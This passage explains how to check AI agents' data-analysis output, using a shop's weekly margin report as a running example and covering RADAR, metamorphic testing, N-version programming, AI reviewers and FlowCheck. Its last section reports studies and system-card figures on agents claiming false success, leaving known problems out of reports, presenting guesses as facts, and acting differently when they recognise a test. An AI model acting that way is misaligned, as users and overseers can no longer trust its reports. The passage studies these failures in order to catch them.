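Data from other tables can partly replace a history. *Auto-Test* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a large collection of tables to learn which values belong in common kinds of columns. One rule applies when at least 85 percent of a column's values look like countries, and it flags values that clearly don't, such as the misspelling "Liechstein". Another applies when 98 percent of the values are valid dates and would flag the entry "new facility". The rules work on tables that are new to the system, and the researchers had users of programs such as Excel in mind.

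An unusual value isn't necessarily wrong, so these rules use two thresholds. In the country rule, a value must score above 0.75 on a country test to count towards the 85 percent, but the rule flags only values that score below 0.01. Chen and colleagues note that without this gap, a similar test for first names would treat the rare name Omayra as an error.

General rules of this kind are less useful for the shop's own product codes. A program can learn the form of such codes from the company's data. *Automatic String Data Validation with Pattern Discovery* (2024) describes one in use at Ant Group, where staff previously wrote the patterns by hand and had to rewrite them whenever a format changed.

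An AI model can also write rules before the first run. *A Multi-Layer Testing Framework for Automated Data Quality Assurance* (2026) compares three sets of rules on 16 planted faults:

| Rules | Faults caught |
|---|---|
| A few written by hand | 7 of 16 |
| More written by hand | 16 of 16 |
| A few written by hand, plus rules from a language model | 16 of 16 |

The model saved work but found nothing that the fuller set of handwritten rules missed. Still, a shop owner who would never write 20 rules could ask an agent to write them. But an agent that has misunderstood "margin" would probably write rules that fit its misunderstanding.

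### Comparing each operation with the data

RADAR, the data-analysis agent that Yan and colleagues presented in September 2026, checks operations it proposes against what it has already found in the data. It doesn't depend on earlier runs.

RADAR begins by recording what each file contains, where the content is and how much of the file it has inspected. It describes each sheet of a workbook separately and groups related files, such as one file per year, so that the agent can consider them together. A language model then lists the pieces of information needed to answer the user's question, and RADAR retrieves rows and passages for each one. RADAR also reports to the agent which parts of the sources it is showing and what it has left out.

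The agent then works through typed operations, each with a fixed set of fields to fill in. The eight types include loading a table, listing the values in a column, running a query and submitting an answer. For a query, the agent names the input tables and the result table. RADAR saves these details with the result table's columns and row count, so it can check later operations that use that table.

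In an ordinary script, one line of code may open a file, filter it and join it to another, so checking software would have to work out which tables are involved. Chen deals with this problem similarly in the web collection system described earlier, where the language model fills in typed settings for a scraper instead of writing free-form code.

When RADAR detects a problem, it can reject an operation before it runs and explain the conflict, let the operation run and return a warning with the result, or attempt a limited repair. For example, when a query fails to run, a language model rewrites it, and RADAR rejects the new version if it uses different data sources from the original.

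Warnings are for results that look suspicious but may be right. If a filter or join returns no rows, RADAR examines the values involved and reports what it finds, and the agent decides whether to accept the empty result. In one task, an inner join silently dropped a year of data. The agent's own inspection showed that the year was missing, and RADAR's record of that output led the agent to fix the join.

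### When RADAR rejects a filter value

Suppose the agent filters the shop's sales table for "completed" orders, which the table labels "paid". RADAR can reject the query before it runs, but only if it has a complete list of the labels in that column.

The rule uses three numbers: how many different values the column contains (d), how many values the agent's listing returned, and a maximum length for such lists (τ). The list is complete if

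- d is greater than 0 and no larger than τ,
- the list has d entries, and
- no entry appears twice.

If the column has three labels and the list contains all of them ("paid", "refunded" and "canceled"), RADAR rejects a query for "completed" and shows the agent the three labels. If the column has 12 labels and the list contains only ten, the query runs, because "completed" may be one of the other two. The query also runs if the list comes from a preview of the first 100 rows, because a later row may contain the label.

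The rule covers only filters that require a text column to equal a particular value. RADAR skips any check that doesn't cover the query's structure or that it lacks the evidence to run. A query can therefore pass because it is right, because no rule covers its mistake, or because the agent hasn't inspected enough of the data.

### When RADAR stops a join

The second rule applies to the task described earlier, in which an agent merged two top-five rankings and got 25 rows instead of five. RADAR's records show that both tables have more than one row, and it finds no pairing condition in the query, so it stops the query from running. In the paper's example, the agent responded by pairing the entries by rank, which gives five rows.

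Sometimes a user does want every combination, such as every product in every size. The agent can then state that this is intentional, and the query can run.

A join with a key doesn't trigger this rule, even if the key appears several times in both tables. Suppose a report joins revenue from one table to units sold from another on customer and date. If a customer has two revenue rows and three unit rows for the same day, the join returns six rows, so the report counts the revenue three times and the units twice.

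The checks around a join described earlier can detect this error. *Pipeline Denotational Design* (2026) describes a method meant to prevent it. The method tracks what each row of a table represents, such as one sale or one customer's total for a day, and allows only operations that combine these levels of detail correctly. It also generates queries to check conditions that depend on the data itself. According to the paper, testing on a sample of the data isn't enough because the sample may not contain the rows that cause the error. For example, a sample with one revenue row and one unit row per customer and day would give the right totals.

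### How much RADAR reduced silent errors

Yan and colleagues ran RADAR on the same 1,054 tasks and with the same AI model as DS-STAR, the agent whose failures they had audited. They also ran RADAR with parts removed to measure the effect of those parts.

| System | Silent errors |
|---|---|
| DS-STAR | 405 |
| RADAR | 289 |
| RADAR without its initial exploration of the data | 409 |
| RADAR without checks, feedback and repair | 377 |

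Non-deliveries also fell, from 84 with DS-STAR to 24 with RADAR, so RADAR did not reduce silent errors by giving up more often.

Removing the exploration added 120 silent errors, while removing the checks, feedback and repair added 88. An agent that knows its files better from the start apparently avoids many mistakes that later checks would otherwise have to catch. The two figures can't be added together, since they total 208 and RADAR had only 116 fewer silent errors than DS-STAR. The second test removed rejection, warnings and repair together, so it doesn't show how much the two rules above contributed.

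The improvement differed greatly between types of error. These figures are shares of delivered results:

| Type of silent error | DS-STAR | RADAR |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong scope or selection | 17.6% | 15.6% |
| Wrong transformation, such as a faulty join | 12.4% | 3.7% |
| All types | 41.8% | 28.1% |

Transformation errors fell by 70 percent, which fits the rules about joins and empty results. Scope or selection errors, such as using the wrong records or period, fell by only 11 percent. They now make up more than half of RADAR's silent errors.

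RADAR was also cheaper and faster than DS-STAR on KramaBench, one of the three tests. All 104 tasks together cost $1.16, compared with $3.47 for DS-STAR, and the average task took 89 seconds instead of 307. The highest-scoring of the existing agents on that test cost $6.38 and took 636 seconds per task. The two rules compare stored records without another call to an AI model.

On another test, DABStep, RADAR more than doubled DS-STAR's accuracy on hard tasks, from 22.8 to 47.1 percent. On easy tasks, RADAR scored 80.6 percent and DS-STAR 86.1. That is a difference of four answers out of 72, which could be chance, but it is no reason to expect these checks to help with simple work. The shop's weekly margin is closer to an easy task than a hard one.

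### Checks that need the owner's definitions

RADAR can reject a label that isn't in the data, but it can't determine which of the existing labels the owner meant. For example, the sales table covers both November and the past 30 days, so a filter for either reading of "last month" fits the data. Yan and colleagues deliberately leave such decisions to the agent, which probably explains why errors of scope barely declined. Some of these errors leave evidence in the data, like the missing year, but many don't.

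A check can catch the others only if somebody has first written down the intended definitions. *GROUND* compares each query with a company's approved measures, joins and filters. Its example data covers repairs at car dealers, where one repair order can fill several rows. A query fails the check if it counts rows instead of distinct order numbers, leaves out a required filter, or answers a question about a period without filtering by date. The agent gets a list of violations and has up to three chances to revise the query or decline to answer. The system's evaluation uses the same checks, so a good score shows that its queries follow the written definitions, but not that the definitions match what people wanted.

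Written definitions can also reveal that a request is ambiguous. The system that Lee tested on artificial business data answers a request for "gross revenue", which matches one definition, but asks the user which definition to use for "revenue", which matches two. This decision doesn't depend on the AI model noticing the ambiguity. When Lee let the small model choose between definitions instead, it avoided a few unnecessary questions but gave four times as many wrong answers to ambiguous requests.

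In the final test of 80 tasks, the system returned 37 answers. The 24 answers to questions with a clear meaning were all correct. For the other 13, the system should have asked the user about the question or declined to answer. For a larger model without definitions or checks, 75 percent of answers were wrong or inappropriate, compared with 35 percent for the system. Lee discloses that the system's list of synonyms had included phrases from the test questions. They were removed before the test but may already have influenced the design, so the results may be too favourable.

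The shop's owner might define margin in writing as sales minus the cost of goods, divided by sales. Software could then check every Monday that the script divides by sales. But if the owner also wanted to subtract delivery charges and forgot to write that down, the script would pass the check with the wrong margin.

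## Checking a result when the right answer is unknown

Even a script that follows the owner's written definition can get the margin wrong, and the owner has no correct figure to compare it with. Software testers call this the oracle problem, and they face it with most programs. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) surveys 694 publications on the subject and related areas from 1978 to 2012.

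An oracle is a way of judging whether an output is correct. Except in trivial cases, every oracle accepts some wrong results, rejects some right ones, or cannot judge the results for certain inputs. Watching for crashes, for example, causes few false alarms but misses every silent wrong result. If no automatic oracle is good enough, a person has to judge each output, which takes time.

An owner who doesn't know the correct margin can still compare the result with other outputs of the same script, the output of a second script, an AI model's review, or a rule the owner has stated.

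### Relations between outputs

Some outputs must be consistent with each other, even if nobody knows what each should be. Adding a filter must never increase the number of rows, and twelve monthly totals must sum to the yearly total. Checking such relations is called metamorphic testing, and *SilentProbe*'s comparison of three calls is one example.

In the shop, the script could calculate revenue and cost for the whole week, then for each day separately. It would use revenue and cost because they can be added across days, which margins can't. Suppose the shop made 250 sales that week, the last 50 of them on Sunday, but the sales service returns at most 200 sales per request and the script never fetches the rest.

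| Period | Revenue | Cost | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday to Saturday, six runs added up | $8,000 | $5,800 | 27.5% |
| Sunday, one run | $2,000 | $1,200 | 40% |
| All seven days added up | $10,000 | $7,000 | 30% |
| Whole week in a single run | $8,000 | $5,800 | 27.5% |

The missing $2,000 of revenue reveals the error, even though a margin of 27.5 percent looks normal. The check works because the weekly request reaches the limit of 200 sales but the daily requests don't.

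Comparing daily and weekly totals does not catch an error that affects both runs equally. If the script counts a refunded $500 sale as revenue, the extra $500 appears in both totals. The totals also match if the script computes margin as a share of cost instead of revenue.

A different relation would catch the refund error. The owner's agent could add a made-up $100 refund to a copy of the sales sheet and run the script again, and revenue should fall by $100. Unlike the check on daily totals, this one can only be written by someone who knows how refunds should affect revenue.

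A relation can also be wrong for the measure being checked. Daily counts of different customers don't add up to the weekly count, because someone may buy on both Monday and Friday. An agent that expected the two to match would raise a false alarm nearly every week.

### Comparing two programs

If two programs give different answers to the same question, at least one answer is wrong. This sets a minimum for how often the programs fail. Let e₁ and e₂ be the shares of inputs on which each program is wrong, and d the share on which they disagree. Since every disagreement involves at least one error,

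d ≤ e₁ + e₂, and therefore (e₁ + e₂) / 2 ≥ d / 2.

Suppose two agents each write a script to calculate the weekly margin, and the owner runs both on data from 50 past weeks. If the margins differ in ten weeks, or 20 percent, at least one script is wrong in each of those weeks, so the average error rate of the two scripts is at least 10 percent.

If the scripts never disagree, the minimum number of wrong results is zero, but that doesn't show the results are correct. Both scripts could compute margin as a share of cost instead of revenue, and they would then agree on a wrong figure in all 50 weeks.

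The argument also assumes that only one answer is acceptable. If one script reports 30 percent and the other 30.2 percent because they round costs differently, the owner may accept both, so the comparison needs a tolerance.

In *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025) use the same reasoning to define "incoherence", the probability that two programs a model writes for the same task give different outputs on a randomly chosen input. The model's error rate on the task is at least half its incoherence.

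The researchers tested 16 models on two sets of short Python tasks, MBPP and HumanEval. Each model wrote ten programs per task, and the researchers compared the programs' outputs on 1,000 generated inputs. They used reference programs only to measure how often the method was right. The table shows averages across the models.

| Measure | MBPP (426 tasks) | HumanEval (164 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks with errors in which the programs disagreed | 69% | 66% |
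| Error rate, all tasks | 30% | 11% |
| Error rate, tasks without disagreement | 19% | 5% |

Agreement made errors less likely, but on MBPP almost one output in five was still wrong when the programs agreed.

Comparing more programs exposed more errors but cost more. With GPT-4o, comparing two programs identified 40 percent of the MBPP tasks that had errors, comparing ten identified 72 percent, and comparing 50 identified 81 percent. The total cost rose from $9 for ten programs to $44 for 50. Making the model's output more random also exposed more errors, because the programs then differed more.

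These tasks were short and self-contained, and the models are now old. A stronger model might disagree with itself less often, either because it is right more often or because it repeats the same misreading. The coding agents repeated a misreading when all five of their fixes for a bug failed.

### Programs that fail on the same inputs

In N-version programming, separate teams write versions of the same program, and the majority answer is taken as the result. Engineers had hoped this would make software reliable. If two versions each fail on one input in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both fail on only one input in a million.

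Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption that different versions of a program fail independently. Working separately, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Every program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more inputs and compared the outputs with those of a program they trusted.

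The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on about 1 percent of inputs. But two or more programs failed on the same input in 1,255 cases, and in two of those cases eight failed. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, according to the blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026).

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, the programs had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student checked for only one of these angles. Knight and Leveson attributed this to a weak grasp of geometry rather than an unclear specification.

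The result started a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method, and three former students argued that Knight and Leveson had measured a casual programming process, and that a more rigorous one would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment with six programs, they had found only one identical pair among 82 faults before the programs were accepted.

*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* points out that different faults can make programs fail on the same input, so counting identical faults doesn't test whether programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson found no sign that their critics had tested this. A NASA study of 20 programs, whose team included one of the critics, did test it and also rejected independence. In 2005, Cai, Vouk and Lyu, who was one of the former students, still called the reliability of the method and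 the correlation of faults "a debatable topic".

The evidence favours Knight and Leveson on independence. They claimed that a system with multiple versions may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that multiple versions are useless.

### Repeating the experiment with agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to five agent systems running 23 models. Each combination wrote the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 initial tests, and 27 of those programs then made no errors on a million inputs.

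The remaining programs often failed on the same inputs. At least two programs failed on each of 429 inputs, compared with the 115 such inputs expected if they failed independently. Changing the programming language or the agent system didn't solve the problem. Of the 146 pairs of failing programs in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

The main cause was a geometry mistake. Each program had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which depends on the smallest circle that contains them. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. The two circles are often the same, so a program with this mistake can pass 200 tests.

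Taking a majority vote still helped. All possible groups of three programs averaged 131 failures per million inputs, compared with 387 for single programs. Much of the improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for more than half of the single programs' failures. But if two of the three programs contain the circle mistake, their wrong answer wins the vote.

Shared errors also occur outside geometry. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined the answers of many models on two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on one leaderboard and 42 percent on the other. Models were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they came from the same developer or were more accurate. An owner who checks a result by comparing the two best models may therefore get a less independent check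 than expected.

*CausalVerify* (Zhang, Parra and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from statistics in which models from two companies both estimated the effect of a treatment as 5.075, while the reference answer was 1.428. Both models had made the same mistake, applying a standard routine to data that covered only part of the required range, so their agreement to three decimal places did not show that the estimate was right.

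The comparison is more useful if the second calculation shares as little as possible with the first. A second script that reads the same faulty price table can't reveal the fault. The owner could instead compare the script's weekly revenue with the payments that reached the shop's bank account, after allowing for fees and delays. Comparing revenue, cost and the number of sales separately also helps, because errors in them can cancel out when the margin is calculated.

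### Models that check their own programs

Agents often test the programs they write, and an owner may take "all tests passed" as evidence that the result is right. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) found that a model can be good at writing programs and much worse at testing them. The 17 tasks came from finite element analysis, a method used, for example, to calculate how a structure bends under a load. A test counted as successful only if it accepted a correct program and rejected the faulty ones chosen for that task.

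| Model | Correct programs | Successful tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.1% | 49.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.4% | 82.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.1% | 74.3% |

Of the 15 models in the study, Fable wrote the most correct programs, but only half of its tests were successful. Luna wrote far fewer correct programs but better tests.

In another part of the study, six models worked as agents that could run and revise their code before submitting it. The researchers examined the 249 cases in which an agent submitted a wrong program. In 73.1 percent of these, the agent's tests covered too few situations. In 70.3 percent, the agent relied on generic consistency checks, which a wrong program can pass. In 28.5 percent, the tests contained the same error as the program. A case could have more than one of these problems.

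AI models made these classifications. Three judges agreed completely on 104 cases, and a fourth model decided the other 145, so the percentages are approximate.

The finding about consistency checks also applies to the shop. If an agent reports that the daily totals add up, it has ruled out some errors, but it hasn't shown that it calculated the right margin.

Hamdi and colleagues then had one agent write the program and another test it using only the task description and the program's behaviour. The tester also decided when the program was ready. The better of two such pairings had an estimated 88.8 percent chance of solving a task three times in a row, compared with 78.8 percent for the best agent working alone.

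Part of that difference may come from the models used rather than from separating the jobs. The pairs used Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, while the agents that worked alone used six other models. Without tools, all six had written fewer correct programs than Fable or Astra. A fair comparison would also need results for Fable and Astra working alone as agents.

### Asking a model to review the work

A second model that reads the finished script can find errors, but it may also object to correct code. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested twelve models as reviewers of computer chip designs. The models rarely missed a fault but routinely rejected correct designs. They did this much less often when they reasoned before giving a verdict instead of afterwards. Testing with artificially planted faults also made the models look more reliable than they were, and some of their correct verdicts rested on false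 claims about the design.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) reports a similar pattern for mathematics. Two models compared problems in ordinary language with versions written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. They found most of the mismatches but raised so many false alarms that people had to sort through the results. The models were better at finding explicit discrepancies than at noticing subtle changes in meaning, which is the skill needed to check whether a script matches its owner's request.

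Reviewers can also miss errors. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), models looked for flaws in data-analysis tasks that experts had already corrected. The best model exactly identified 13 of the 24 issues the experts had found, and five models together identified 20. In one example, the reference program filters out some genes although the instructions don't mention a filter. The results don't include the time needed to sort the models' useful findings from the rest.

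A tool that checks code can perform much worse on real code than on prepared examples. *scicode-lint* (2026) describes a tool that uses a language model to look for methodological mistakes in scientific Python programs. Its accuracy was 97.7 percent on files made for testing and 62 percent on code from published research. Only 24 percent of the findings it labelled critical were valid.

False alarms matter most when errors are rare. Suppose 2 percent of the shop's reports are wrong, and a reviewer flags 90 percent of the wrong reports and 20 percent of the correct ones. The share of its warnings that are justified is

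(0.02 × 0.90) / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.20) = 0.08.

Only about one warning in twelve would point to a wrong report. The owner would get about eleven warnings a year and would probably start ignoring them.

Asking the reviewer to demonstrate an error can filter out some false alarms. For example, a reviewer that says the script mishandles refunds can supply a small table with one refund and the total it expects. Running the script on that table shows whether the script behaves as the reviewer described. The owner still has to decide which total is right, but that is much easier for one refund than for a week of sales.

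### Rules stated by clicking

The owner may know what should happen but not how to express it in code. FlowCheck, which Vir and colleagues presented in October 2026, lets users of small web applications state such expectations by clicking on the page.

In the shopping page described earlier, a valid promotional code produces the message "Discount applied!" but the total stays the same. With FlowCheck, the user clicks the "Apply" button to choose the action, then clicks the total to show what it must change. The user can also specify that the new total must depend on the code entered. FlowCheck turns this into a rule:

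P(w(total, r(promoInput)) | A(applyPromoBtn)) = 1.

Here A is the user's action, w is a change to something on the page, and r is the information used for that change. The 1 means that the change must follow the action every time. A 0 would mean that it must never follow. For example, adding a product to a wish list must not change the total.

FlowCheck then searches the application's code, without running it, for each path the program could take after the click. The rule fails if any path ends without changing the total, or if the new total doesn't depend on the promotional code. The same application code and rule always give the same result, whereas an AI reviewer's result can vary.

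To find out which rules users would need, the researchers had three AI systems build and repeatedly modify four applications. They observed 23 different failures. In one, clicking a thumbnail opened the wrong full-size picture. In another, after a request to allow several speakers per slot, an application for scheduling speakers also stopped limiting each speaker to one slot. FlowCheck's rules could fully express 11 of the 23. Others depended on things such as dragging and swiping, which are hard to check without running the application.

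### How FlowCheck compared with AI reviewers

The main test used four new applications modelled on Amazon, Twitter, Airbnb and Slack. The researchers wrote 14 to 21 rules for each and had an agent plant 30 faults that broke about half of the rules. FlowCheck found all 30 without a false alarm. Three AI models reviewed the same code with three different prompts, and the best combination, Claude Opus 4.7 with the most detailed prompt, found 26.

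The models were good at spotting mistakes within a few lines of code. They more often missed faults that affected only one path, such as a booking page that updated the price for up to four guests but not for larger groups. They also missed faults that arose from how two buttons interacted.

Sometimes a model found a fault but dismissed it. In the Amazon-style application, the button for saving a laptop as a favourite did nothing for one type of customer. A model labelled this "dead code, not a defect" because the application was currently set to a different customer type. The more detailed prompts made the models read the code more thoroughly, but also made them more likely to accept it as correct.

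The comparison gave FlowCheck an advantage, because every planted fault broke a rule that the researchers had already written in FlowCheck's language, while the models had to work out for themselves what the application should do. The result shows that FlowCheck reliably translates rules into checks. The researchers had not yet run a study with users, so it is unclear whether ordinary users would write the right rules. The applications were also small, with about 300 to 900 lines of code, and FlowCheck can't fully check applications built with common frameworks such as React.

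Models can also write the rules. In a small trial on one application with seven planted faults, models found more faults when they wrote rules first than they had with their best prompt. Claude went from five to six, DeepSeek from three to five, and Gemini from three to four. But more than half of Claude's rules were invalid, mostly because of wrong names or syntax.

FlowCheck verifies where a value comes from but not the arithmetic. If the shopping page multiplied the total by 1.2 instead of 0.8, the customer would pay more after entering the code, and the page would still pass the rule above. A similar tool for the shop's report could confirm that the margin depends on both sales and costs. It would catch a script that ignored the invoices, but not one that divided by cost instead of sales.

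### Test rules in spreadsheets

*Spreadsheet Guardian* (Kulesz, Käfer and Wagner, 2016) describes an earlier system that could check calculated values in spreadsheets. A few willing users wrote test rules, and the software ran them in the background for everyone who worked on the file. It warned anyone whose change broke a rule, even if that person had never written a rule. The researchers divided the work this way because they doubted that most people could be persuaded to inspect their spreadsheets.

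Tests of the system with 29 spreadsheet users and 42 computer science students suggested that it was easy to learn. After changing a spreadsheet, participants with test rules judged its correctness more realistically than those who had only general automatic checks.

A shop owner could test a script that calculates profit margin without knowing the right margin for any real week. With invented sales of $100 and costs of $70, the script should report 30 percent. A script that divides profit by costs instead of sales would report 43 percent and fail the test. But an example with no delivery charge can't show whether the script handles delivery charges as the owner wants.

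## What agents tell the user about doubtful results

A check protects the shop owner only if its result reaches the Monday email. When something goes wrong, the agent has to notice it, decide that it matters and mention it in the final message. If the agent succeeds at each step 80 percent of the time, given that it succeeded at the steps before, the owner learns of only about 51 percent of the problems (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

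### Where a warning gets lost

Suppose three of the 60 invoices won't open. The agent may never notice, because the script skips them without leaving a record. It may see three errors in the log and decide that 57 invoices are enough. Or it may know that the margin is incomplete and still describe it as "based on this week's invoices".

Agents fail at all of these steps. In *SilentProbe*, they rarely tried another value after an empty result. In Ambig-DS, some noted an ambiguity while working but didn't tell the user. In its assessment of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

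Better checks help an agent that overlooks problems, but not one that notices them and leaves them out of its message. Ordinary code can put the number of unreadable invoices in every email, so the owner doesn't have to rely on the agent to report them.

### An agent that left out known problems

Rawat and Flek (2026) tested CMBAgent, an open-source agent system for scientific research, on 18 astrophysics tasks in *Plausible but Wrong*. Fourteen were calculations with known answers, using a standard cosmology program. The system scored an average of 0.85 out of 1 with the program's documentation and 0.15 without it. Without the documentation, the code in about 47 percent of runs ran with mostly suitable settings but returned wrong numbers. Even with the documentation, most runs of one task left out a setting, which made the results wrong by a factor of about 100,000. These runs used GPT-4o-mini,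 so a current model would probably score higher.

The other four tasks were research problems, with five attempts each. For these, the researchers also judged whether the agent disclosed problems such as implausible values or data that couldn't support the conclusion. The agent failed to disclose such problems on all four tasks.

In one task, the agent had to estimate the mass and concentration of the dark matter around a galaxy. The data can't separate the two well, because a heavy, spread-out cloud fits about as well as a lighter, denser one. The five mass estimates differed by a factor of up to 800, and three runs gave physically implausible concentrations. In one run, the agent remarked on the stretched shape of its plot, a sign of this problem, but added no caveat to its estimates.

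In another task, the agent used the brightness of exploding stars to estimate two numbers. It got the share of dark energy in the universe right. It also reported the universe's current rate of expansion, which nobody can determine from these data alone. The value it gave reflected only the range of 50 to 90 that it had allowed in advance. Rawat and Flek criticise the agent for treating the expansion rate as an unknown, but the prompt in their appendix includes that instruction. The agent should have warned that the number was meaningless. Similarly, an owner who asks for the margin on every product may get a percentage for a product whose cost the script filled in with a default.

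The study covers one system with a few runs per research task, and the researchers made the judgments about disclosure themselves. The agent didn't volunteer these problems, but the study doesn't show whether the agent could have listed them if asked.

### How false success depends on the task

In a small experiment with browser agents, two models each attempted four web tasks 20 times. A program then compared the final page with a success condition that the models had not seen. The table shows how many of the 20 runs failed while the agent reported success.

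| Task | Mistral Small | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Log in | 0 | 0 |
| Add elements until there is a given number | 18 | 20 |
| Use controls that appear and disappear | 20 | 19 |
| Delete elements until one is left | 12 | 2 |

No agent reported failure in any of the 160 runs, although five of Mistral's deletion runs reached the step limit without a conclusion. Neither model was more reliable on every task, so an owner can't judge an agent's reports on one job by its record on another. Twenty runs are enough to take the difference between 12 and 2 seriously, but not the difference between 18 and 20.

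The agents could report some failures. When the experimenter ended the session halfway through the login task, Mistral Small reported the problem in 18 of 20 runs. A login page that reappears is much easier to notice than an extra element in a list that otherwise looks correct.

An older model, Llama 3.3 70B, failed the login task in 34 of 89 runs. It logged in, took the "Logout" link as evidence of success, and then clicked it. It then reported success, citing the "Login" link that had reappeared. After the experimenter moved the logout link further down the page's list of elements, the failures did not recur in 26 further runs, although the model was presumably no better at recognising when it had finished.

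One person ran this experiment on small models, so its rates don't apply to the best current agents. The shop can still use the same method and have software check the "Sent" folder for the report instead of relying on the agent's message.

### Errors that become false statements

Wu studied a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends the results to its owner's phone. The study sorts its 22 incidents by how each error escaped notice.

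| How the error escaped notice | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The operating system or another platform behaved unexpectedly | 1 | A messaging app folded long messages without warning |
| The code relied on a wrong assumption | 4 | A model left out one line, so the later fields moved into the wrong places |
| A program discarded the error or its cause | 5 | An alert contained only "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" |
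| The system turned an error or unlabelled text into a false statement | 4 | A news digest described a crisis that never happened |
| Someone missed a set-up step, or a diagnostic tool didn't work | 8 | A finished job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule |

The false crisis began with one malformed character in a web page the assistant had saved. Each night, a job sends about 290 notes to an AI model, collects the main points and has the model look for common themes. The character interrupted the job while it was writing a request, leaving the request incomplete, and the receiving program rejected it with the error "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".

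The job printed this error to the same channel as its results, so the script saved the error text as if it were a point from the notes. The model then searched the saved text for themes, found repeated platform errors and wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis". (Hugging Face is a website that hosts AI models.) The assistant sent the analysis to the owner as a routine digest.

The most important repair was a single instruction that sent error messages to a separate channel. The shop's script could make the same mistake by writing "Error 503" into the price column. The model that drafts the email might then say that the supplier has suspended sales.

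Errors stayed hidden for 13 hours to 60 days. In the 13-hour case, the agent saved a note that it had completed a task. The file it used also controlled the system, and the note switched on a mode in which the model answered every message with a code word. Another program removed the code word before delivery, so the owner got no replies.

In the 60-day case, a backup kept failing because the operating system blocked scheduled programs from using the disk. It also blocked the tools meant to find the cause, so they returned nothing, and the system recorded this as normal.

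People found about 70 percent of the failures by reading the assistant's output, although the system had 4,286 automatic tests and 827 further checks. This share partly reflects selection, since an error that a test caught right away would not have become a silent incident. Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents and found that the existing checks could not have fully prevented any of them. Checks added afterwards would have at least partly blocked a repeat of 13 of them.

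All of this comes from one system with one unusually attentive owner, who set aside half an hour a week to read its output. Claude helped build the system, classify the incidents and write the paper, and nobody independent repeated the classification. The proportions may be very different elsewhere, but any automation where a model writes the final text could turn a stray error message into a confident paragraph.

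### Are false claims of success becoming rarer?

Developers publish some relevant test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Digital Applied (2026) quotes figures from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on how often models summarised failed coding sessions dishonestly:

| Model | Dishonest summaries |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% |
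| Claude Fable 5 | 4.6% |

The rate fell sharply and then levelled off. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, released in September, reports that the model is less likely than earlier versions to claim falsely that it has completed a task. But it is more likely to follow an app developer's instructions to state something it knows to be false, if it considers the harm small. An assistant told to keep customers reassured might therefore leave out a warning.

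Agents' behaviour at work can also look worse than their test scores. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) summarises Anthropic's review of 886 sessions in which its own staff used Mythos 5. The model's recurring problems included skipping checks that took almost no effort and presenting guesses as facts. The summary lists patterns without giving a rate, but it concerns the same generation of models as the 4.6 percent figure.

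Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 percent of the test transcripts for Mythos 5.2, and 35 percent for Mythos 5.1, showed signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice. Anthropic says little about how this changes the results, so the models could be more or less honest in tests than in ordinary use.

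False claims of success after coding sessions have probably become much rarer in Anthropic's models, according to the company's own measurements. Other false reports may not be rare, though. An agent that misreads "margin" and reports the wrong figure as finished isn't being dishonest, because it hasn't detected the error.

### What a useful report contains

At present the shop owner's email consists of one sentence: "Your margin last week was 30 percent, based on 60 invoices." If the script could open only 57 of them, a better version would be:

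> The margin for November 30 to December 6 is 30 percent, but this result is partial. It covers $9,600 of the week's $10,000 in sales. The other $400 has no cost yet because invoices 1182, 1190 and 1207 would not open. Unless those goods sold at a loss, the full margin is between 28.8 and 32.8 percent. I read all 240 catalogue prices, all 250 sales and 57 of 60 invoices. The supplier's prices are from December 4, and I retrieved them on December 7. Sales are dated by Los Angeles time. I assumed that refunds reduce sales and that delivery charges don't count as a cost. I checked that no product appears twice in the cost table and that daily sales add up to the weekly total. I haven't compared the figures with bank deposits because the weekend's deposits have not arrived.

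The owner can use the range to judge how much the missing invoices could matter. The known costs are $6,720, so if the remaining goods had cost nothing, the margin would be ($10,000 − $6,720) / $10,000 = 32.8 percent. If they had cost as much as they sold for, it would be 28.8 percent. An owner who would act the same way at either figure can ignore the three invoices for now.

The expected numbers have to come from sources outside the script's own tables, such as the total on the supplier's website, the payment company's count of sales or the number of files in the invoice folder. Otherwise the agent might compare the script's 200 prices with a count of those same 200 prices and report that the catalogue is complete, even if some prices are missing. If no outside figure exists, the agent should list the expected number as unknown.

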